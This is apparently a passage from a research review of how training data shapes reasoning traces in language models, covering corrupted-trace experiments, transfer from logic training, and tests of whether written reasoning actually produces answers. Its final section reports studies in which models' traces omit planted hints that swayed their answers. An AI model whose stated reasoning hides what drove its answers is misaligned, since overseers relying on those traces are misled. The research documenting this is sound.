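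They conclude that short solutions reflect how the questions are posed. But after the question changed, over 90% of the solutions with correct answers still had no unnecessary steps, so the model could usually select what a new question needed. Its habit of computing towards the end explains some of its mistakes but doesn't explain why it usually succeeds.

Training on the longer traces also had a benefit. Two models trained this way answered 67% and 69% of the 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 47% to 59% for three models trained on short traces. The longer traces included steps the question didn't need, which may have given the models practice with longer calculations.

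### Traces from another problem

If a model learns from the content of worked solutions, it should do badly when that content is wrong. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by pairing each training problem and its correct answer with the solution steps from an unrelated problem. The resulting model learned to write steps that were well formed but made no sense. When asked about a shark's bones, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the right answer, 11.

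The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from this model and others trained on the same problems. In the scrambled versions, the researchers randomly reordered the tokens in the first sentences of each trace and left the rest intact.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
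| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with swapped traces scored 82%, but the model that wrote no trace scored 88%, so the 82% doesn't prove that a trace's content is irrelevant. The swapped traces contributed nothing, and the model worked out the answers internally, which it could do for the short problems that make up most of the test. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. Beyond the training range, it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would score about 15%.

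None of the swapped model's traces was valid, yet the model was plainly calculating something. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful computation, and that their experiments don't measure whether a trace is faithful.

The content of the traces made a large difference on long problems. At 15 operations, a model trained on valid traces got 98.8% right, while models trained on swapped traces or no traces got 20% to 25%. Swapped traces keep the form of a solution but lose its content, so form alone can't explain the first model's success.

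Models trained to find paths through mazes gave a different result. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes training them on logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. According to *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating traces as thoughts, accuracy stayed high when all the logs came from other mazes and dipped only when the training data mixed these with correct logs. The models even did well on unfamiliar types of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because those mazes had a new layout but the same grid size, whereas longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. A model can do only a limited number of these internally before it has to write some down.

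### Scrambled traces

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did no measurable harm, even on problems longer than those in training, although none of the resulting traces passed the checks. The number of sentences was rounded up, so this affected about 21% of the tokens. In the Salt Marsh trace, it would affect only the first sentence, which copies the number 18 from the problem. The first step of a solution can't depend on earlier ones, so it's often a value the model can look up again in the problem. The result shows that a trace can be useful without being readable, but the scrambled part was also the easiest to do without.

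With 30% of sentences scrambled, accuracy fell sharply on long problems, but on those with 15 operations it was still 75%, compared with 25% for the model with no trace. Scrambling destroys the order of the tokens but keeps the numbers. In one example, the model wrote an unreadable block, then two normal steps that took the correct values, 13 and 22, from it. In another, it took 5 from the block when it needed 19, which made its answer wrong.

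Scrambling therefore damages the form of a solution more than its content, while swapping does the opposite. A model can evidently store intermediate results in text that no person could follow. But scrambling more of the trace made the model worse on long problems, and scrambling all of it was worse than providing no trace.

### Four habits and wrong answers

Small models trained from scratch get all their mathematical knowledge from the training examples, whereas a large model already has a great deal before mid-training and may need examples only to learn how to use it.

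Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They applied the same RL to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Wang and colleagues also compared in OctoThinker. Both models scored low at first, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

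Before RL, Qwen already checked results, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed these habits. After the same RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

The model improved just as much when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers. Examples with an empty trace, or with meaningless filler as long as a real trace, left it at about 30% to 35%. The benefit therefore did not come from correct answers or simply from having room to write more.

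They repeated the experiment with more general text. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the four habits and rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten pages with the habits, Llama again roughly matched the Qwen model from the earlier experiment after RL. It improved little when trained on an equal amount of rewritten pages without the habits, so the question-and-answer format doesn't explain the gain. This is the closest of their experiments to mid-training. But Qwen2.5-32B was instructed to include the habits only when rewriting the pages that showed them, so Llama was still learning partly from a stronger model's way of working.

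### Skill or style

These results may mean that the habits are real skills. Backtracking is useful in Countdown because a solver who can't abandon a bad start will often fail. When Llama had learned all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, as one would expect if the reward favored useful habits. During its own RL, Qwen moved from spelling out its checks to trying one combination after another without comment, so it kept searching even after it had dropped much of the wording.

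On this reading, it isn't very surprising that wrong-answer examples worked, because the experiment removed correct answers but not valid steps. A failed search can consist almost entirely of true statements, such as that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Such an example can still show correct checking even though its final answer is wrong.

The other reading is that the examples taught a style. A thousand solutions to one game can hardly have taught Llama arithmetic, so they must mainly have changed how it used what it already knew. Gandhi and colleagues also had a language model count how often each habit appeared, without judging whether the checks were right or the backtracking was justified. A model that often writes "let me check" would score well on this measure even if its checks never caught an error.

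The comparison with filler shows that the content of the habits mattered, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the gains from RL. The evidence fits best with a limited skill, knowing when to check or start again, which helps only a model that can already do the individual steps. Researchers could test this directly by counting only the checks that catch a real error and seeing whether that count predicts the gains.

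### Broken examples for models that already know mathematics

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) broke the examples in more ways and used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,618 long traces from another model. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
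| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Two thirds of steps deleted | 53.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters, while the content of its steps has little effect. Putting the steps in random order removed all the benefit of training on the traces, while false arithmetic removed less than half. Style alone didn't help. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote answers nine times as long, but was no more accurate.

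The collapse when all digits were random shows that content does matter. With 70% of digits replaced, the original digit still appears in its place 37% of the time, and each of the other nine only 7% of the time. The right digit is still the most likely one, and the model could already calculate. When every digit is random, the right one is no more likely than any other, and the model may have learned to write random numbers. Some of the smaller differences in the table are also uncertain. For example, most of the gap between correct traces and traces with wrong answers comes from three AIME problems.

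RL can repair even more damage, at least on easy problems. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on solutions to school word problems, with realistic errors such as multiplying instead of dividing. They tried 361 versions of the training data and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Fine-tuning on correct solutions gave 43.6% accuracy, and fine-tuning on fully corrupted data gave 13.8% on average. After RL, accuracy was close to 60% in every case, while RL without fine-tuning reached only 35%.

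Eight short examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to a score of 69.3% after RL. These examples can't have taught the model any mathematics, so they must have helped through their form. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, which suggests that differences of several points may be due to chance. With 32 attempts per problem, RL alone reached 80.1% and the other versions were less than 10 points ahead. So the examples mostly made the model more likely to give solutions it could already find, in the exact format the marking program required.

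Misra and colleagues say that fine-tuning teaches form and RL teaches reasoning. But OLMo 2's mid-training data already included problems based on the same collection. Fine-tuning may have taught only form because the model had already learned the rest in earlier training, so the experiment shows little about what mid-training teaches.

Training on wrong answers can make a model worse. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve about 7,000 school word problems using different strategies, such as working backwards, and then trained it on its own solutions. After training on 16 correct solutions per problem and then RL, the model averaged 48.1% pass@64 on six harder mathematics tests, compared with 44.2% after RL alone. When it was trained instead on solutions that followed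 the strategies but ended in wrong answers, it did worse than with RL alone on all six tests.

This seems to contradict the Countdown result, but the wrong solutions were probably wrong in different ways. A failed Countdown search can contain many correct calculations and checks. A wrong answer to a short word problem usually comes from a misreading or a calculation error, so the model was training on its own mistakes. Another possible explanation is that Llama's Countdown examples came from a stronger model and added habits Llama lacked, whereas here the model had written the solutions itself. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which explanation is right.

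### The missing experiment at full scale

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a large model on deliberately broken solutions at the scale of real mid-training. RRV and colleagues call their procedure mid-training, but they used a small model and a few thousand questions. The Countdown study's 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics are about one three-thousandth of what PRISM used, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned their larger model on fewer than 5,000 examples.

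The result could change with more data, because billions of tokens of false steps might damage a model's arithmetic. A few thousand examples, even with false steps, can alter its habits without undoing the arithmetic it learned from trillions of tokens. The small iGSM models, which learned everything from the traces, lost most of their ability on long problems when the content was wrong. A large model in mid-training is somewhere between these two cases, probably depending on how much mathematics it has already learned.

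An informative experiment would mid-train separate copies of one base model on billions of tokens of valid solutions, solutions swapped between similar problems, or the same problems with answers only. Every copy would then get the same RL and be tested on problems of increasing length. If the swapped solutions worked as well as the valid ones even on long problems, mid-training would mainly be teaching the form of a solution. The iGSM results suggest that testing only short problems would not be enough, because the model trained on swapped traces solved nearly all of those too.

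## Whether training on formal logic carries over to other tasks

If mid-training teaches inference itself, practice in one subject should help in others. Artificial logic is a better test of this than mathematics, because worked solutions in mathematics also contain formulas and facts that are useful in physics or programming. In artificial logic, a program generates made-up facts, applies fixed rules of inference to them and writes out the proof. The proofs contain no facts about the real world, so if a model does better at chemistry after training on them, it can't be recalling chemistry from them. It could still have picked up a habit, such as writing longer answers or finishing them properly.

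The generator that Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, describe produces examples like this:

- Premises: G → Q, F → P, G ∨ F
- Rule: constructive dilemma
- Conclusion: Q ∨ P

In words, G implies Q, F implies P, and at least one of G and F is true, so at least one of Q and P is true. The letters don't stand for anything. The program works backwards. It chooses the conclusion, finds a rule that yields it and writes down the premises the rule needs. It can then lengthen the proof by treating a premise as a new conclusion to be proved.

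### Additional logic training

Early collections of artificial proofs used a limited or arbitrary set of deduction rules. In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) chose rules that can be combined over several steps to derive every other deduction rule. Models trained on these proofs also reasoned better on other deduction problems.

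In 2024 the same group ran a much larger trial of what they called additional logic training. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on a more varied set of long artificial proofs. A later summary in Japanese, *大規模言語モデルに推論を教えるための人工論理推論コーパスを用いたアプローチ* (森下, 森尾 and colleagues, 2026), reports gains of up to 30 points in logic, 10 in programming and 7 in mathematics, and a gain of 5 points on BBH, a mixed set of hard tasks. The "up to" figures come from the tests that improved most, so typical gains were smaller. The gains in programming and mathematics are more interesting than the gain on BBH, which includes logic puzzles, because the proofs contained no programming or mathematics.

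Smaller fine-tuning studies since then have found less carryover. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on proofs from two artificial collections. Training on proofs in ordinary English raised its accuracy on a separate logic test, Multi-LogiEval, from 40.5% to 71.3%. But the original model reached 59.4% when the prompt included worked examples, so training beat better prompting by only about 12 points. On FOLIO, another logic test, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 57.1%, or five more correct answers out of 203. Training on proofs in logical symbols produced cleaner individual steps but lower accuracy on both tests.

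In *LogiNumSynth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on artificial problems that combine logic with arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B gained an average of 4.9 points on four logic tests and 0.7 on six mathematics tests. Even the 0.7-point gain is weak evidence about logic training, because for the mathematics tests the researchers used training problems with easy logic and harder arithmetic. The other model, Llama-3.2-1B, gained most on LogiQA, from 12.9% to 23.4%. LogiQA questions have four options, so the model still scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It had probably learned to give a usable answer more often.

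### Derivations before language

Cheng and colleagues began training with logic, using a model with 254 million parameters and about 2.5 billion tokens of derivations, which used 247 rules of inference. Given the premises, the steps so far and the goal, the model learned to predict the next step. The loss covered only that step.

The researchers then replaced the parts of the model that convert tokens into internal activity and back with randomly initialized ones, and trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The replacement removed the vocabulary of the proofs and any tendency to produce particular symbols, so anything the model carried over had to be in its middle layers.

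At the end of training, the model that began with formal logic derivations averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on web text. It reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text, far more than the number of derivation tokens it trained on. Models that began with other artificial data scored lower, at 80.3% for nested brackets and 76.8% for procedures such as sorting.

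The choice of tasks may have favored the models that started on artificial data. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of those models reached 80% on it, so they would have dropped any task on which only the ordinary model succeeded. They also ran each full experiment only once, and the differences in predicting web text were tiny. The tasks covered skills such as word forms, string manipulation and reading comprehension, but not multi-step reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers also didn't test whether the advantage survives fine-tuning. Early training on logic may help a model learn language faster, but that isn't yet evidence that the model reasons better.

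### Reinforcement learning on richer logics

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from RL. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a problem generator that controls the length of a proof and the kinds of inference it needs. Each problem describes people using invented five-letter words, as in "If anyone is abcde, then they are bcdef", and offers four possible conclusions. The program builds a proof for each conclusion, then breaks three of them by removing or altering one fact or rule. The model has to find the conclusion that still follows.

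The simplest version uses only "if-then" rules. The others add "and", then "not", then "or", and finally rules about everyone. Let D be the number of levels in the proof and T the number of RL steps that a model needs to reach 90% accuracy. In every version, the results closely followed

$$T = a\,D^{\gamma}$$

where a is a constant. The exponent γ rose from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training with the simplest logic and six times as much with the richest.

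Qwen3-4B, the main model, averaged 49.4% on eight mathematics and science tests before training on formal logic. After about 100 RL steps, its average had risen by 2.3 points with the simplest logic and 6.3 with the richest. The problems in the simplest logic were up to 96 levels deep and those in the richest were at most eight levels deep, so the variety of inferences evidently mattered more than the length of the chain. Longer training on deeper problems in the richest logic increased the gain to 10.7 points.

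The researchers give an example of what may have transferred. The problem is to count the whole numbers k from −500 to 500 for which the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one solution. The original model reduced this to a quadratic equation but checked only values of k for which the two roots coincide, and got the problem wrong in all eight attempts. The trained model also checked for values where the roots differ but only one keeps the logarithms defined. It found that every negative k works, and gave the right answer, 501, in seven of eight attempts. The logic problems with "or" also require checking each possible case, but one chosen example can't show how often this explains a gain.

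Some of the improvement came from solving a wider range of problems, not just from solving the same ones more often. In the best model, pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, rose from 40.0% to 66.7% on AIME 2024. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, however, average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 48.2% while pass@8 fell from 76.3% to 72.2%, so the model became more consistent without solving a wider range of questions.

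Other RL experiments also found that artificial reasoning tasks can improve mathematics scores. *ReSyn* (2026) reports gains on GSM8K and AIME 2024 from artificial reasoning tasks that included no mathematics data. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), adding artificial logic problems to RL on old AIME problems raised mathematics scores by 3.0 to 3.7 points on average. But when the researchers also added ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract grid puzzles, AIME scores fell by 3.9 to 5.0 points. That drop is only one or two problems per competition, but it doesn't support the idea that training on any kind of abstract puzzle improves mathematics.

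### Perfect proofs and poor transfer

ScaleLogic also trained the same model in other ways on the same problems, with about the same number of training examples. For fine-tuning, a program supplied complete, correct proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | New logic problems | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |
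| RL, reward for answer format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| RL, random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| RL, reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |

Fine-tuning gave the best score on logic and halved the score on everything else. On GPQA-Diamond the model scored 9.2%, when guessing would earn 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer, and it's unlikely to have lost half of its knowledge. The model had also learned from the proofs to be brief. Its correct answers to logic problems averaged 6.6 statements, compared with 50.5 for the RL model. It may have tried to answer every question with something like a short logic proof.

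These proofs contained only the finished derivation, while the RL model had to look for a proof, and its answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training. As in the star graph, the finished text may have hidden the search that produced it. Fine-tuning doesn't always do this kind of damage, since fine-tuning on the long traces that Li and colleagues used, which included reconsidering and checking, raised mathematics scores. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the RL model's own successful traces could show whether the benefit depends on RL or on the text.

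The longer answers after RL are another reason for caution about its gains. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length, and the researchers trained it with that mode off, so RL on logic may partly have brought back a habit the model already had. The two control rewards don't rule this out, because they made answers shorter. Still, the longer answers did contain real inference, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. A theorem prover checked 1,768 correct answers from the RL model, and 94.6% of the statements in them followed from the given facts. In 89.4% of the answers, the earlier statements were enough to establish the final one.

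Even the models trained on the deepest proofs gradually became less accurate as the test proofs got longer, approaching the level of guessing at about three times the depth they were trained on.

### Fictional people and real questions

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested transfer to questions that require combining facts from several documents. They used a program to generate fictional worlds of 25 people, an article about each person, and questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The model received all 25 articles with each question, and the RL reward depended only on its final answer.

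After training on 10,000 such questions, Qwen3-0.6B raised its F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, by 56% to 131% on five sets of multi-document questions, most of them about the real world. These percentages are large partly because the model started low, at 0.14 out of 1 on one set. Training on artificial arithmetic stories, family trees and puzzles about liars also helped. RL on real questions still worked better than RL on invented ones.

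To measure how much of the improvement came from answering in the right format, the researchers rewarded some models for format alone. Qwen3-0.6B hardly changed, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a format. The same reward raised another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.02 to 0.43 F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of the transfer in the Qwen3 models came from learning to combine facts, but their figures don't quite support this. Format training raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.59 to 0.64 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.67 after RL on arithmetic stories, so format could account for more than half of the gain from the stories.

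Fine-tuning again helped much less than RL on other tasks, though it did little harm. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3 model on worked solutions to the arithmetic stories raised its accuracy on such stories from 2% to 77%, above the 65% that RL achieved. But its F1 on HotpotQA rose from 0.36 to only 0.40 with fine-tuning, compared with 0.48 with RL. The larger model's F1 fell slightly with fine-tuning.

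As RL progressed, the traces for real questions also contained more of the correct intermediate answers. This suggests the models were finding the facts they needed, but the measure only checks whether an answer appears somewhere in the trace. A model that named more people and places would score higher even if it didn't connect them properly.

### Translation without judgement

In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) asked whether parts of logical reasoning help with the whole task of judging validity, which here means identifying which of six conclusions must follow from some premises. One part is translating a sentence into symbols. For example, "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x(Fx → Gx), where F means "is a rath" and G means "is uffish". The unusual words are borrowed from Lewis Carroll or made up in his style. Another part is building a countermodel, a small imaginary world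 in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false.

In principle, someone who can translate sentences and search for countermodels has a method for judging validity. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 100,000 examples of each skill, separately and together.

| Training | Translation | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Translation | 95.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
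| Countermodels | 4.3 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| Both | 95.7 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

The model learned to translate almost perfectly, but its judgement of validity didn't clearly improve. Its accuracy on validity rose by 3 points, or nine questions out of 300, which could easily be chance. After training on both parts, accuracy on validity fell by 15 points, mostly because the share of answers that chose a conclusion dropped from 97.3% to 61.0%. Some of the remaining answers copied out the list of conclusions, and some gave a long chain of numbered steps, in the style of the training data, without reaching a choice. Among the answers that did choose a conclusion, accuracy was 37.7% before training and 35.0% after.

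This is a real failure to transfer, but the experiment made success difficult. The model built a correct countermodel less than a quarter of the time, so it had mastered only one of the two parts. The translation task required only a single formula, so it gave the model no practice in using the formula. Rabern and colleagues also point out that the training data included no validity problems and no general instructions. Kong and colleagues' theory of reusable parts suggests that a few examples connecting the parts might have made a large difference.

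### What reaches mid-training

None of these studies added logic during mid-training as developers practise it. The table shows where each one stands.

| Study | Stage | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Before pre-training | Better on simple language tasks, reasoning not tested |
| 森下 and colleagues | Further training of a released model | Gains in mathematics and programming |
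| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Gains on other logic tests |
| Liu and colleagues (LogiNumSynth) | Fine-tuning | Mostly small gains |
| Rabern and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No clear gain in judging validity |
| Wang and colleagues (ScaleLogic) | Fine-tuning and RL | Large loss with fine-tuning, gains with RL |
| Kabra and colleagues | Fine-tuning and RL | Mixed with fine-tuning, gains with RL |

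Additional logic training comes closest to mid-training on formal logic, because it used a large, varied set of written proofs. But it started from finished models, and Zhou and colleagues class it as fine-tuning. It makes it plausible that training on proofs during mid-training would carry over to other tasks, but doesn't establish this. Direct evidence about transfer in mid-training comes from other subjects and is less encouraging. In PRISM, mid-training on mathematics alone didn't raise Granite-3.3's science score. Olmo 3's mid-training included artificial puzzles, but the developers' comparison didn't isolate the puzzles' effect.

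The RL results are less certain to apply to mid-training. Most mid-training teaches a model to imitate text, as fine-tuning does, and in both direct comparisons, imitating finished solutions transferred worse than RL. The Qwen3 models had also trained on a lot of reasoning data before RL on artificial logic problems. RL may have taught them to use abilities they had gained from that data, in which case the same problems might do little for a model without those abilities.

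The failures of fine-tuning don't establish whether mid-training on formal logic would carry over to other tasks either. Mid-training usually mixes in general text, which should make the model less likely to treat every question as a logic exercise. It can also use proofs in ordinary English that include the wrong turns and checks made along the way. Evidence from the other stages suggests that such a mixture would transfer better than bare derivations, but this is still a prediction about mid-training.

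## Tests of whether the written steps produce the answer

Checking each step of a trace shows whether the trace is valid, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that the model used it to reach the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a question about an invented people called the Huhulians. If 30% of Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The answer is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. A model that recalled 7.2% and wrote the multiplication around it would have a valid but unfaithful trace. A model that misread 24% as 20%, and so answered 6%, would have an invalid but faithful trace.

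No one can fully describe the computation inside a large model, so experimenters can't compare it with the written steps. Instead, they change the steps or the question and see whether the answer changes too. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it influences the answer in this way and supports the same conclusion as the answer.

### Cutting the trace and inserting errors

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its traces off after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what was left. If the answer after one sentence already matches the answer after the full trace, the later sentences probably didn't produce it. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. When the mistake changed 24% to 20% in the Huhulian trace,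 the assistant evidently used the altered number. It went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67% instead of its original answer, 7.2%.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
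|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

The model's answers depended on its written steps in algebra, but hardly at all for science questions that it could answer without them. In logic, the steps often changed the answer but rarely improved it.

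Replacing the written steps with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more tokens to process. Rewording the steps barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the useful information was in their meaning rather than their phrasing. On seven of the eight test sets, written steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's. On addition problems, models also relied less on written steps when they were larger or the sums were shorter.

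### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced another test in 2023. The experimenter asks a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues used hints such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an opinion attributed to an authority. These hints influenced the models' answers, but the traces gave other reasons.

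In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and a language model judged that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, looser marking and updates to the model may explain the difference. Marking the same traces with a second method raised the overall rate from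 69.7% to 82.6%, so these percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted hints more often than other models do. But hint tests measure whether a model discloses an influence, not whether its steps produce the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write a biased argument for option C, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace, and found that even traces that never mentioned the hint carried part of its effect. A trace can therefore help produce an answer even if it leaves out something else that influenced it.

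### The point at which the answer settles

Modern traces can run to thousands of tokens, and some of the steps may matter much more than others. In June 2026, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. If p_i is the model's confidence after i sentences, measured by the probability of the answer's first token, and p_0 is its confidence without a trace, the settling point is the sentence with the largest rise:

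$$i^* = \arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For example, if confidence is 0.1 at the start and 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95 after the first four sentences, the model settled on its answer at the third sentence.

The change was usually abrupt. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Much of the trace came after the settling point. Google's gemma-4-26B typically settled after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the set of problems, while gpt-oss-20b settled after 43% to 68%. The settling point depended more on the model than on the task or its difficulty. Still, gpt-oss-20b wrote traces more than twice as long when it was initially confident in a different answer, so it explored more on some problems than on others.

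Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the settling point "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the settling point, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. With half of the numbers changed, the rates fell to 27% and 72%.

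The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers removed the rest of the trace when they altered the earlier numbers, so the model had no chance to recover, but they left the earlier steps intact when they altered the later numbers. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the answers depended partly on the later steps.

"Epiphenomenal" is also a judgement made in hindsight. If a check that confirmed an answer had instead caught an error, the settling point would have come later and the check would have counted as useful. The results show that much of a typical trace doesn't change the answer, but they don't show that a model would be as accurate without checking.

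The sentence at the settling point may not be essential either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that cutting a trace at the steps where the answer's probability jumps did less harm, on average, than cutting it at random, contrary to its prediction that the answer would depend on these steps. One explanation is that the text before the jump already contained enough for the model to work out the answer.

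### One word that starts long reasoning

Some models can answer with or without a long trace, depending on the format of the prompt. In January 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Mid-Think* that a single opening word can have much the same effect. Qwen3-8B scored 21.3% on AIME problems when the prompt included an empty thinking section, which normally turns long reasoning off. Adding "Okay" after that section raised the score to 55.3%. With "Okay" and no thinking section, the model scored 72.7%, about the same as in its normal thinking mode (71.6%).

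The trigger seems to come from the training data, where many traces begin with "Okay". In another model, whose training traces began with "We need", the later tokens attended most to "We". Starting its answers with "We" in a similar mixed format raised its MATH-500 score from 82.4% to 88.8%.

The word "Okay" triggered a way of responding that Qwen3-8B had already learned, and the longer reasoning that followed raised the score. The word contains no mathematics, so it can't have taught the model anything. A stylistic habit can therefore raise the score on hard problems by 34 points or more, if the model has already learned to reason at length.

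This matters for mid-training because the mid-trained Granite-3.3 also began its solution to the car problem with "Okay, let's see". Part of its higher score may come from learning when to reason at length, and part from learning how to do it. An easy first step towards separating these would be to start the base model's answers with "Okay". If it still did badly, its low scores would probably not be due to missing the right opening word.

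### Harder problems

Yang and colleagues' results also show that long traces help most on hard problems. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its score by 11 points on MATH-500, where it scored 83.2% without thinking, and by 50 points on AIME.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) tested more directly whether models use their written steps. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved in at least three steps, altered one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of altered traces that led to a wrong answer.

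| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

These columns aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two. They therefore also changed numbers in BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems, and Gemma gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, 16 times as often as on GSM8K. Inserting false statements in the same kind of arithmetic problem led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. The difference suggests that Gemma was calculating with the numbers it had written, because both changes should have caused similar error rates if hard problems were just easier to disrupt.

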